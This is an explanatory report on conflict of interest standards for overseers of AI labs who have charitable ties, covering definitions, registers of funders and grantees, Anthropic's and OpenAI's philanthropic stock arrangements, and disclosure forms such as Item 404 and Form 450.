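# Conflict of interest standards for people who oversee AI labs and have philanthropic ties

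## Who oversees AI labs, and what a conflict of interest is

Conflict of interest standards are rules for people whose judgment others have to rely on. They set out which outside ties a judge, doctor or company director must disclose, and when they must leave a decision to someone else. Such rules are newer at AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Some labs have given outsiders formal power over their conduct, and some of those outsiders also run, fund or depend on charities. Those charities may receive money from a lab, its investors or its rivals.

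A hypothetical trustee sits on a body that elects directors of an AI lab. She owns no shares in the lab, but she runs a charity full-time, and the lab's founders, whose wealth is mostly its stock, may become donors. The directors she elects can delay a product on safety grounds. A delay can lower the share price, leaving the founders with less to give and perhaps less inclined to give it to her charity. Nobody has promised her anything, and she may well vote just as she would without the charity. Still, most people would hesitate to call the possible donation irrelevant to her role at the lab. Explaining why requires a definition of conflict of interest and, before that, a description of what she and other overseers can decide.

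### What overseers can decide

An overseer is anyone with a formal role in supervising or advising on a lab's conduct. Google and its parent Alphabet are ordinary for-profit corporations, while OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a stated public purpose (Lévesque 2026, *Public Good or Private Gain?*). The table follows Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*, for the two labs' arrangements, and *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, for directors' general powers.

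| Overseer | What the person can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company director | With the rest of the board: strategy, and who runs the company | The boards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's companies |
| Nonprofit director | Who sits on the board of a company that the nonprofit controls | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the OpenAI company |
| Trustee who elects directors | Who fills certain board seats | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of seven directors |
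| Safety committee member | Whether safety procedures suffice and, where the committee has the power, whether a release goes ahead | The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Advisor, paid or unpaid | Nothing directly; the advisor recommends | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |
| Outside evaluator | What to test and what to conclude, within the access the lab grants | A research group that tests a model before release |

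An overseer can influence a decision without voting on it. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer of the company's board. An observer hears what the directors hear and may shape their decisions, so a rule that covers only voting would not apply to the role. The trustee's power is also indirect, because she cannot stop a release herself but helps choose people who may be able to.

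Lévesque doubts that any of these structures has much effect, arguing that the leading companies all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. If that is right, a conflict of interest policy addresses only part of the problem. It can keep an overseer's private ties out of a decision, but the company will still need capital.

### The 2009 definition and the account behind it

In 2009 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, published a definition of conflict of interest that many writers on medicine have since adopted. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, professionals have a conflict of interest when their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence how they judge or act on a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever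 the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate and even desirable, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

The trustee's primary interest is to choose directors who will hold the lab to its purpose. Her charity's income is a legitimate secondary interest. The conflict is the risk that concern for that income will bias her choice of directors.

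The wording goes back to a 1993 article by Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher who later served on the committee. Rodwin quotes it at length in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, a 2018 law review article. Thompson wrote of conditions in which judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one. He held that professional duties determine the primary interest, and that people generally agree these duties come first, even if they dispute what the duties require. He wanted to stop financial gain and the desire for prestige from dominating professional decisions, or appearing to, but not to abolish them. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) narrowed the definition by requiring that the risk be substantial and that people reasonably believe in it. Both requirements matter to the trustee. The head of a charity probably has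 a conflict if a founder already gives to charities like hers and has asked to see her budget, but she has none if the founder might one day give to any of ten thousand charities, including hers.

Rodwin, a legal scholar, thinks the medical definition is a step backwards from the law's older one. In law, a person has a conflict of interest when they are obliged to serve a party or perform a role and have incentives or competing loyalties that encourage them to breach that obligation. Rodwin objects that "primary interest" makes an obligation sound like one interest among several, that it is hard to establish when influence has become "undue", and that the definition does not distinguish self-interest from divided loyalty. The second objection has less force against the 2009 text, which states that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The other two apply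 directly to AI labs, because overseers have accepted a duty and charitable ties often affect their loyalties more than their finances. It is therefore safer to define an overseer's conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence the overseer's judgment about the duty they have accepted.

### Why honesty does not settle the matter

A conflict of interest exists whether or not money would sway the person who has it, though people who learn they have one often reply that it never would. The National Academies give two reasons for leaving motives out of the test. Outsiders can rarely infer motives, since a professional decision usually rests on many considerations and small judgments. Seriously investigating them would also be slow and would invade the privacy of the person under suspicion and of others. Thompson adds that decision makers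 do not always know their own motives.

Judging people by their decisions alone, and not their finances, is difficult because most of those affected by a decision cannot assess its quality, and the few who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on either side, so whether people accept them depends on trust in whoever made them. Both points apply with some force to AI oversight, because informed people differ on the technical question of whether a lab's safety testing is good enough for a release, and much of the evidence stays inside the company.

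A decision can be good for an organization and still involve a conflict of interest. *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026), from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gives an example. A trustee's husband, a decorator, offers to paint the village hall for half the usual price. The charity would save money, and accepting may be the right decision. The trustee still has a conflict because she has an interest in her husband's fee, and the board must record it and deal with it.

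### Conflict and appearance

An appearance of conflict exists when a reasonable, informed outsider would doubt a person's impartiality, whether or not anything has impaired it. In *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Robert Collins, a federal judge who was also a charitable trustee, on the board of Loyola University in Louisiana. A developer named John Liljeberg was negotiating to buy university land for a hospital, which needed a state certificate. On 12 November 1981, Collins attended a board meeting that approved further negotiations. On 30 November, a company sued Liljeberg over who owned the corporation that held the certificate, and the case was assigned to Collins. He ruled for Liljeberg. While the case was pending, Loyola had agreed to sell Liljeberg 80 acres for $6,694,000.

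A lower court found that Collins had forgotten about the university's interest by the time of the trial. An interest he did not remember could hardly have swayed him. The Supreme Court still voted five to four to uphold the decision to throw out the judgment. Federal law disqualifies a judge whose "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", and the majority held that a reasonable person would have expected Collins to know about the interest. The majority also faulted him for neither stepping aside nor disclosing the interest when he learned of it on 24 March 1982, while the losing side could still ask for a new trial.

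That statute binds federal judges, who face stricter rules than company directors, so the result doesn't automatically apply to an AI lab. But the case shows that people can reasonably doubt a person's impartiality even when the gain would go to a nonprofit and the person had no improper motive.

Thompson and the National Academies are still wary of "appearance". Policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts suggest that a conflict becomes actual only once someone has given in to it. By then, they point out, it is a different offence, such as misconduct or bribery. Avoiding this confusion means distinguishing the risk that a decision will be distorted, an outsider's doubt about the decision, and proven distortion, and treating only the last as wrongdoing. A loose notion of appearance also lets badly informed critics cast suspicion on proper conduct, which the words "reasonable"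 and "informed" are meant to prevent.

### Money, loyalty and institutions

The Charity Commission's basic guidance, *Managing conflicts of interest in a charity*, divides conflicts into two kinds. A financial conflict arises when a trustee, or a person or organisation connected to the trustee, could get money or something else of value from a decision. A loyalty conflict arises when a trustee might be unable to decide in the charity's best interests for another reason, such as when the decision involves their employer or another charity where they are also a trustee.

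Most policies focus on money. The National Academies' reason is that money is easier to measure, and so to regulate fairly, than other interests, not that it corrupts more. The law also treats the stake of a spouse or close associate as the person's own, which is called an imputed interest. The trustee in the example falls between these categories, because a donation would go to her employer and not to her, but her salary and standing depend on how well her employer does. Calling her "financially disinterested" in the lab would be accurate, since the phrase means only that she holds no financial stake in it, but it would leave out the donation.

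People disagree about how far to pursue non-financial ties. In the speech *Back to Basics*, Will (2026), a sitting judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, complains that inquiries into directors' independence have drifted towards friendships, charitable service and "other tenuous ties", so directors cannot tell in advance whether they will be considered independent. That is a fair objection to disqualifying people over such ties, but a weaker objection to recording them. Whether an overseer's convictions about AI can amount to a conflict is even more contentious.

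Organisations, like individuals, can have conflicts of interest. Rodwin gives the example of an institution that evaluates a medicine while earning income from its sale. An outside evaluator that depends on a lab's fees has a comparable conflict, even if none of its staff own shares in the lab. So does a nonprofit that supervises a company it partly owns, as the OpenAI Foundation does with its 26% stake. Recusing one person does little to address such a conflict, because the colleagues who take over depend on the same income.

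### Two boards and the duty of loyalty

Some overseers have promised loyalty to two parties, a problem that has little to do with private gain. The duty of loyalty requires someone who holds power on another's behalf to use it for that other party's good. Will calls it "a state of mind" that demands "an undivided allegiance". *The Delaware Way* explains that a director may not put a personal motive ahead of the company and its stockholders, whether by steering a contract to a friendly firm on unfair terms or by profiting from confidential information. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide.

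Delaware courts treat disloyalty more severely than carelessness. They normally don't second-guess a board that decides with care and in good faith if a majority of its directors have no conflict of interest. If a majority does have a conflict, the board may lose that protection, and the directors must generally show that a self-dealing transaction was entirely fair to the company. A company's charter can also free directors from personal damages for lapses of care, but never for breaches of loyalty.

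The duty of loyalty depends on the post. A charity trustee must consider only what is best for the charity. A public benefit corporation's director must balance several interests, which makes disloyalty harder to spot. Discussing ordinary companies, Will warns that a board able to justify anything by pointing to competing interests "becomes accountable to no one". An unpaid advisor may owe the lab little beyond what a contract requires.

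Someone who sits on two boards owes each the full duty of loyalty. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, discussing the Delaware case *Trados* (2013), reports that a director with several such obligations gets "no dilution" of loyalty and no "safe harbor". The law firm Davies' *Governance Insights 2025* (2025) quotes the Court of Chancery as saying that there is no conflict while the interests of the two bodies align, but an inherent one once they diverge. A lab director who also chairs a charity can serve on both boards for years without a conflict, until the lab considers a grant to the charity or the charity prepares a report critical of the lab.

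Authorities disagree about whether a clash between two duties is a conflict of interest. The National Academies reserve that term for a clash between a primary and a secondary interest, and call a clash between two duties, neither plainly superior, a "conflict of obligation". In UK company law, *A company's directors* (2008), Part 10 of the Companies Act 2006, expressly counts "a conflict of duties" as a conflict of interest. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the lab and the charity may each treat the director's duty to it as primary and the duty to the other as secondary. Each can then apply its ordinary policy, and the director may have to step aside in both places.

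### Five responses

How strict a response should be depends on how severe the conflict is. The National Academies and Thompson judge severity by how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm would be. The likelihood depends on the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people would be affected, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Undue influence on the trustee is less likely because the money would go to an institution rather than to her, but a gift that covered half the institution's budget every year would worry a reasonable observer far more than a single small one. The harm could be serious because a badly governed AI lab could have wide-ranging consequences and few people can review her vote.

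The mildest response is to disclose the tie to the decision-making body, a regulator or the public. The Charity Commission wants trustees to disclose ties before discussion starts, and warns against quietly dropping out of a vote at the last minute. Thompson considers disclosure necessary but usually insufficient, because the people who receive the information may be unable to judge it or act on it.

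The next option is recusal, which means taking no part in the decision. At a minimum, the Commission's guidance requires the conflicted trustee to leave the relevant discussion, abstain from the decision and vote, and not count towards the quorum (the number of members needed for a valid decision). The trustee at the lab might recuse herself from electing a founder to the board and still vote on other candidates, but that helps little if every election affects her donors.

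A body can also waive the conflict with conditions, by recording its decision to let the person take part and the reasons for it. The overseer can do more than under recusal, but the institution must justify the exception and police it. In medicine, for example, a team may need the knowledge of a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery to design an early trial safely. Thompson would limit the scientist to areas where he or she has unique expertise and add independent oversight, without which management "turns into simply permitting". The conflicted person should have no say in the waiver. Under the UK Companies Act, directors' authorisation of a colleague's conflict is effective only if it would have passed without the votes of that colleague and any other interested director.

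A stricter approach is to remove the interest. An overseer who owns shares can sell them or place them in a blind trust, whose owner does not know what it holds. A charitable tie is harder to remove, because the head of a charity generally knows who its large donors are. Her charity could refuse the founders' money while she serves, but that would leave less money for the people it helps.

The last response is to resign or decline the post. The Commission suggests that charities consider asking a conflicted trustee to resign, or not appointing a conflicted candidate, when the conflict is serious, for instance when a majority of trustees share it or the decision involves significant money or risk. Resignation removes the conflict completely, but the lab loses an overseer. If the people who understand advanced AI mostly work for organisations that the same few donors support, the replacement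 may have a similar tie.

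## Listing the ties: funders, grantees, competitors and advocacy groups

A board cannot manage a tie that it doesn't know about, so a conflict of interest policy usually starts with a register. The register lists each tie between an overseer and an organisation that the lab's decisions could help or harm. These organisations include funders, grantees, rival labs and advocacy groups that campaign over AI laws, though many of the ties listed will never lead to any action.

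Suppose that the charity run by the hypothetical trustee has now applied for a grant from a foundation that one of the lab's founders set up. Her entry might look like this:

| Field | What to enter | The trustee's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The overseer, or the relative through whom the tie runs | The trustee |
| Organisation | Its legal name, and whether it is a funder, grantee, competitor or advocacy group | Her charity (applicant) and the founder's foundation (funder) |
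| Role | Post held, and whether it is paid | Chief executive, salaried |
| Direction of the money | Who pays whom | Foundation to charity |
| Amount | Sums paid, promised and requested, kept apart | $3 million requested over three years; nothing promised or paid |
| Share of the recipient's budget | Yearly amount divided by yearly spending | $1 million of $20 million, or 5% |
| Dates | Start, end and any pending decision | Applied May 2026; answer due January 2027 |
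| Decisions it could affect | Specific powers of the overseer | Electing directors who can delay a product |

A grant's share of the recipient's budget usually matters more than its size. Anthropic is giving at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each, plus free credits for its Claude models, for hosting members of its Claude Corps programme, according to Fortune (2026). The $10,000 is 5% of the budget of a charity that spends $200,000 a year, but 0.1% for one that spends $10 million.

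Recipients depend on funders more than funders depend on recipients, so the direction of the money matters. An overseer who works for an advocacy group can lose a salary, while one whose foundation supports the group can lose its goodwill. Some organisations also need more than one label. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing capacity and holds 13.4% of its stock, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A Google grant to an overseer's employer therefore ties the overseer to both an investor in Anthropic and a rival.

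### How far to follow a chain, and how far back

A workable limit for the register is three steps: the overseer's own ties, those of a spouse and an employer, and the employer's main funders. Recording only the overseer's own finances would miss most charitable ties, while following every link would connect almost everyone in the field to every lab. A "main" funder could be anyone who supplies at least 10% of the employer's yearly budget. That figure is a judgment about which ties are worth the paperwork, and a body with few members could set it lower.

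There is usually little reason to trace funding further back, because dependence shrinks with each step. If a charity gets 20% of its income from a foundation, and the foundation gets 20% of its own from an investor, the investor accounts for 4% of the charity's income. Another 20% step brings the figure to 0.8%. Small nonprofits can be an exception, since a single donor may supply most of the budget. The register should also note whether a main funder holds much of its wealth in a lab's shares, because the lab's decisions then directly affect the funder's wealth.

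A policy can record a distant tie without treating it as the overseer's own. For example, it may attribute a spouse's shares to the overseer but list the funder of the overseer's employer only as background information.

A three-year lookback is a reasonable default because it covers a typical multi-year grant and the talks about renewing it. It would leave out the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended to OpenAI in 2017. The limit should apply only to ties that have ended, so shares that someone still holds, unfulfilled pledges and pending applications belong in the register however old they are. When a tie ends, the person keeping the register should add an end date and keep the row for three more years.

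### Investors who also fund safety work

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a non-voting observer on its board. The New York Times called him the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits in a story of 19 November 2026, reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

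The couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper that they did so to avoid profiting personally from a sale, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removes the couple's private gain, though the nonprofit holding the shares still has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic who posts on X, alleged in September that the couple's Good Ventures Foundation holds the shares. He said they were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The location and value of the stake remain allegations. He concluded that safety groups funded by the foundation cannot judge Anthropic independently, and described one outside evaluator as being on the company's "payroll". That word overstates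 the tie even on his own account, in which the money comes from a shareholder's foundation and Anthropic does not choose the grantees. His narrower point, that a grantee could lose income if the shares fell, is plausible but depends on figures he does not give, such as how much of each group's budget comes from the foundation.

An overseer whose employer receives Moskovitz's money should list the shareholder as "undisclosed" and record the spokesman's answer. It is also unclear which way such a grant would push someone. Moskovitz told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". A grantee who wants to please him might favour delaying a model, even though that could reduce the value of the shares that help pay for the grant.

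Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is in a similar position. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news story from before the listing, names him among Anthropic's first investors. He also funds AI safety groups. His grantees have an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price only if he still owns the stock and his giving depends on it. The register should record whether each condition is true and when someone asked.

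### The shares Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes this as 80% of their wealth, but the company filing quoted in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) covers only their "personal equity in Anthropic". Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and leaves the timing and recipients open. In a register, the pledges count as stated intentions, and a charity can enter a sum only after a founder offers it one.

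The founders would lose little control by giving their shares away. Through a jointly owned company they hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and Sataua reports that each founder can remain a member after giving away 98% of his or her shares at the listing. A charity that receives a founder's shares would therefore be dealing with a donor who still has power over the lab. A register that records only money would miss the two irrevocable proxies in the filing that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares that charities already own (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

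Employees also give to charity, and Anthropic matches their donations. About half of its staff take part, the company told Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. An earlier programme matched the gifts of early hires three to one. According to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus, Anthropic booked $2.1 billion for matching in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses. It issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and another 28 million after September, together worth about $4.9 billion at the offer price of $83. Because hundreds or thousands of employees choose the recipients, an overseer may not know that a gift to his or her charity came from the lab's staff unless the charity checks.

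### The public benefit fund and who decides its grants

The largest single block of stock set aside for giving is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October. It had transferred 846,840,960 non-voting shares by 19 November, 日本時事新聞 reports. The board may add up to 2% of the company's stock whenever the price passes a new threshold, each 50% above the last. The first is $124.50 and the second $186.75. To rule out brief spikes, the price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also exceed the threshold.

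Reports of this stock's value vary widely because they use different share prices. The table applies three prices to the same shares, assuming that the founders sold none in the offering.

| Share price | Founders' pledged 80% | Fund's initial 5% |
|---|---|---|
| About $58.76 (last private round) | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (offer price, 18 November 2026) | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| $88.91 (close, 20 November 2026) | $120 billion | $75 billion |

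A register should give the number of shares, the price and the date beside any dollar figure. Readers can also use these figures to see how much charitable money depends on the lab's share price. A 10% fall from the offer price would cut the value of the founders' pledged shares by about $11 billion and that of the fund by $7 billion.

The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic chose that form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund could help workers displaced by AI, a problem for which Anthropic had already committed $200 million.

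Anthropic's board currently decides who gets the money, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of that board. Once the board approves a governance structure for the fund, named managers will make the decisions instead. The first managers will be Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Jack Clark, along with Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs a health charity.

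Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the trustees "financially disinterested", but that phrase does not cover grants to their employers. Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months and could bar grants to organisations that trustees run. Until it does, any trustee who works for a nonprofit should list the fund as a possible funder.

### The OpenAI Foundation

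The OpenAI Foundation both funds other organizations and oversees OpenAI. Olson put its 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion in October 2026. That figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, so the foundation's entry needs revising whenever investors buy shares at a different valuation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against harms from AI. Because the $25 billion is a commitment rather than a payment, a grantee's entry should show only what the foundation has paid or promised that grantee.

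Grants from the OpenAI Foundation also create ties for people who oversee other labs. Someone who oversees Anthropic and runs a charity that depends on the foundation could gain, through the charity, from a decision that holds Anthropic back. A policy that requires disclosure only of money from the lab being overseen would not cover this tie.

### Three ways the money could sway an overseer

Present grants give the overseer something to lose, because a funder who dislikes a decision can refuse to renew. The overseer may anticipate this even if the funder never complains. These grants are easy to document, because contracts and accounts record them. The pressure is weaker when the grant is small, since a charity that gets 2% of its budget from a funder can usually do without the money.

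The hope of future grants has no such limit, and it leaves little evidence. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand in case the money arrives. But nearly every charity could hope for something from funds this large, and a register that listed every hope would be useless. A sensible rule is that an overseer lists a possible grant only once something specific has happened, such as an application, a meeting about funding, or a donor's request for a budget.

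The third way runs through the funder's wealth, so a charity's income could fall without the funder intending anything. If a funder gives away a fixed fraction of its assets each year, the effect on the charity is simple to estimate:

change in the charity's income = *g* × *a* × *r*

A change in the lab's stock price changes a charity's income by *g* × *a* × *r*, where *g* is the share of the charity's income that comes from the funder, *a* is the share of the funder's assets in the lab's stock, and *r* is the percentage change in the stock's price. For example, a charity might have a $5 million budget and get 40% of it from a foundation that holds half its assets in the lab's stock. If the stock falls by 30%, the charity loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%, of its income. That is $300,000, and two or three people could lose their jobs as a result.

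The estimate may well be too high. Many funders smooth their giving over several years, and one with far more money than it can use well might not cut grants at all. The formula still helps an overseer decide what to ask. An overseer normally knows *g*, but only the funder can supply *a*, and Moskovitz's spokesman has declined even to name the nonprofit that holds the shares.

### Why unconnected experts may be scarce

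Few people can judge whether a lab has tested a model adequately. Some work for the labs and often own shares in them. Many others work for nonprofits. If a handful of donors support most of those nonprofits, it is hard to fill a committee with people who have no tie to any lab or its investors.

How hard it is to find experts with no ties to major funders depends on how much the funders' grants overlap. In a hypothetical field with three large funders, one supports 50% of the experts' employers, another 30% and the third 20%. If the two smaller funders support only employers that the largest also supports, half the employers have no tie to any of the three. If each funder chooses independently of the others, about 28% have none (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8). If no employer is supported by more than one funder, every employer has a tie. A lab that knows only the share each funder supports can't tell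 which of these cases applies.

Anthropic has disclosed the size of its fund and the cost of its matching programme, and the Times has identified the largest donor to AI safety nonprofits. It is reasonable to infer from facts like these that unconnected experts are scarce, but they don't measure how many there are. The number also depends on who counts as an expert. Including university computer scientists, government evaluators and computer security specialists would enlarge the pool, though some of them would need time to learn how labs test their models.

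Researchers could measure how scarce unconnected candidates are by listing the people qualified for a particular role, checking their employers against funders' published grants for the past three years, and counting those with no match. Labs could help by reporting how many candidates they considered for each post and how many they turned down because of ties. If most qualified people have no ties, a lab loses little by excluding the rest, but if only a few do, a strict ban could force it to either make an exception or appoint someone who cannot follow the technical evidence.

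## What to disclose, to whom, and whether disclosure works

If most qualified people have ties to a lab's funders, the lab will probably appoint some of them. It then has to decide who can see the register of their interests, and in how much detail. Trustees need enough detail to judge whether a colleague should vote, while the public needs less. An overseer's family may also have good reasons for not wanting strangers to see any of it.

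Four established kinds of disclosure differ in what people must disclose and to whom. Medical journal authors fill in a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Many US officials, and outside experts on federal advisory committees, file the Office of Government Ethics' confidential Form 450. US charities describe their dealings with insiders in Part VI and Schedule L of Form 990, their annual tax return. Public companies disclose such dealings under Item 404 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Regulation S-K.

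| Form | Who reports | Period | Smallest tie reported | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE form | Each author | 36 months; no limit for support of the article itself | No minimum, and no amounts needed | The journal's readers |
| OGE Form 450 | The official or committee member | Usually 12 months | Investments above $1,000, without exact values | The agency's ethics officials |
| Form 990, Schedule L | The charity | Its tax year | Varies: for example, above $10,000 for a relative's pay | Anyone |
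| Item 404 | The company | Last fiscal year, plus current plans | Above $120,000, with approximate amounts | Anyone |

None of the four forms would reliably reveal that the hypothetical trustee's charity has asked a founder's foundation for $3 million. She would list her job at the charity on Form 450, but not the charity's donors. The charity would state in Part VI of Form 990 whether it has a written conflict of interest policy, and it could leave donors' names out of the public copy. The foundation's return would list the grant only after the foundation had approved or paid it. The ICMJE form has a space for other interests, where she could mention the application if she thought it relevant.

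### What Item 404 catches and misses

Item 404 matters to Anthropic because the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company to describe any transaction above $120,000 in which it takes part and a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers and their close relatives, including in-laws. The company must name the person, explain the connection, and give the approximate value of the transaction and of the person's interest in it.

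The rule works fairly well for family ties. In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to help with safety strategy. It did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Anthropic was then private, but a company registering shares for sale must also cover the two fiscal years before its last one, so Anthropic's 2026 filing had to go back to before the hire. The rule covers Karnofsky's job if he earned more than $120,000 in a year, counting all compensation and not just salary (Posner, *New interps under Item 404, related-person transactions*).

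The SEC enforces its rules on disclosing related-party payments. According to Mondaq, it announced a settlement in January 2025 with a software and payments company that had failed to disclose $4.7 million in payments to the siblings and children of its executives and directors. The company paid a penalty.

Charitable ties can fall outside Item 404 more easily. An interest is not reportable if it arises only from being a director of the other organisation. A lab could therefore give $3 million to a charity whose board includes one of the lab's directors without having to report the gift under Item 404. If the director were also the charity's salaried chief executive, that exception would not apply, and the lab's lawyers would have to decide whether the interest was material.

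The trustee's application falls outside the rule because the money would come from the founder's foundation and the lab would not be a party. It is also unclear whether she would count as a related person, since trustees are neither directors nor executives of the company. The rule does cover holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of its own, but whether each trustee counts as a holder depends on how the law treats their control over the Trust's votes.

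The $120,000 figure may change. *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda on Modernizing Securities Regulation* (2026) suggested raising it or replacing it with a more general materiality test. In November the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) listed Item 404 among the rules it proposed to amend. The existing requirements still apply, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to follow them in their 2027 proxy statements.

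Smaller companies currently have a stricter threshold of $120,000 or 1% of average total assets, whichever is less, and must cover an extra year. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that an SEC proposal from May would remove both requirements. The SEC had not issued final rules by 1 September, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). Anthropic did not register as a smaller reporting company, so this change would not affect it.

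A $120,000 disclosure threshold that suits investors can be a poor guide to an overseer's independence, since that amount could be most of a small charity's yearly budget.

### Choosing the ties, the period and the amounts

The ICMJE form is a good starting point for deciding which ties to list. Authors enter grants, fees, patents and shares, as well as paid and unpaid leadership roles in other boards, societies and advocacy groups. Item 404 has a more useful list of relatives. A form for AI overseers should also cover pending applications and the main funders of the overseer's employer, which neither the ICMJE form nor Item 404 covers well.

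The ICMJE's 36-month disclosure period matches the three-year lookback suggested for the register. Form 450's shorter period works for shares, which people either still own or have sold, but it would miss a grant that ended 18 months ago and that the recipient hopes to renew.

Deciding how to disclose amounts is harder. Without them, a reader of a medical article can't tell a $500 lecture fee from a $500,000 research contract, but exact figures may expose someone's salary or a donor's unannounced plans. One compromise is to give colleagues the exact sums and publish bands based on the share of the recipient's yearly budget: below 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 25%, and above 25%. The trustee's application, at 5%, would fall into the second band. Bands hide some changes, since a charity's dependence could grow from 11% to 24% without changing the published entry, but the person who keeps the register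 would still see the increase.

### Open Philanthropy's decision to stop publishing

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has tried both publishing disclosures and keeping them confidential. Its grant assessors occasionally know an applicant personally. Open Philanthropy says in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that ruling out every such grant would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. It instead requires staff to report potentially relevant relationships to whoever approves the grant, and strongly encourages them to err on the side of openness.

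It also used to include these relationships in its public descriptions of grants. In August 2017 it generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. It explained that its thinking about what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to "unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and ...".

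The privacy argument has some merit. Disclosing a romantic relationship publicly also affects the partner, who may work for the grantee and may never have agreed to publicity. Staff may also be more candid in a confidential report than in a public one, which would help the people deciding on the grant.

The objection to internal disclosure is that outsiders can no longer check for conflicts. GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted a list of Open Philanthropy's grants that showed which ones carried a disclosure. Anyone could use such a list to check how common personal ties were and whether grantees with ties received larger sums. Outsiders can't do this for grants whose disclosures stay internal. Open Philanthropy puts grant investigators through an extra layer of internal review, but the reviewers work for the same organisation and may know the same people.

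A funder could meet part of the objection by publishing less detail. It could state that someone who assessed a grant has a close relative at the grantee, and explain how it handled the tie, without naming anyone. If the grantee is a charity with four employees, readers might still guess who it was. In that case the funder could publish only a yearly count of grants with such ties and how often someone stepped aside.

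Lab overseers have a weaker claim to privacy than grant investigators, at least for their professional ties. They have accepted power over a company whose products affect many people, and the name of an employer's largest donor is not very personal information. It seems reasonable to publish organisational ties by default, and to keep family ties confidential unless the relative holds shares in a lab or a senior post at an affected organisation.

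### Updating the form and checking it

A yearly form goes out of date quickly when charities apply for money all year. Overseers should therefore also report significant changes within, say, 30 days, and confirm before each meeting that nothing relevant has changed. If the trustee only had to file a form each December, she could apply for a grant in May and her colleagues could hold several votes before they learned of it.

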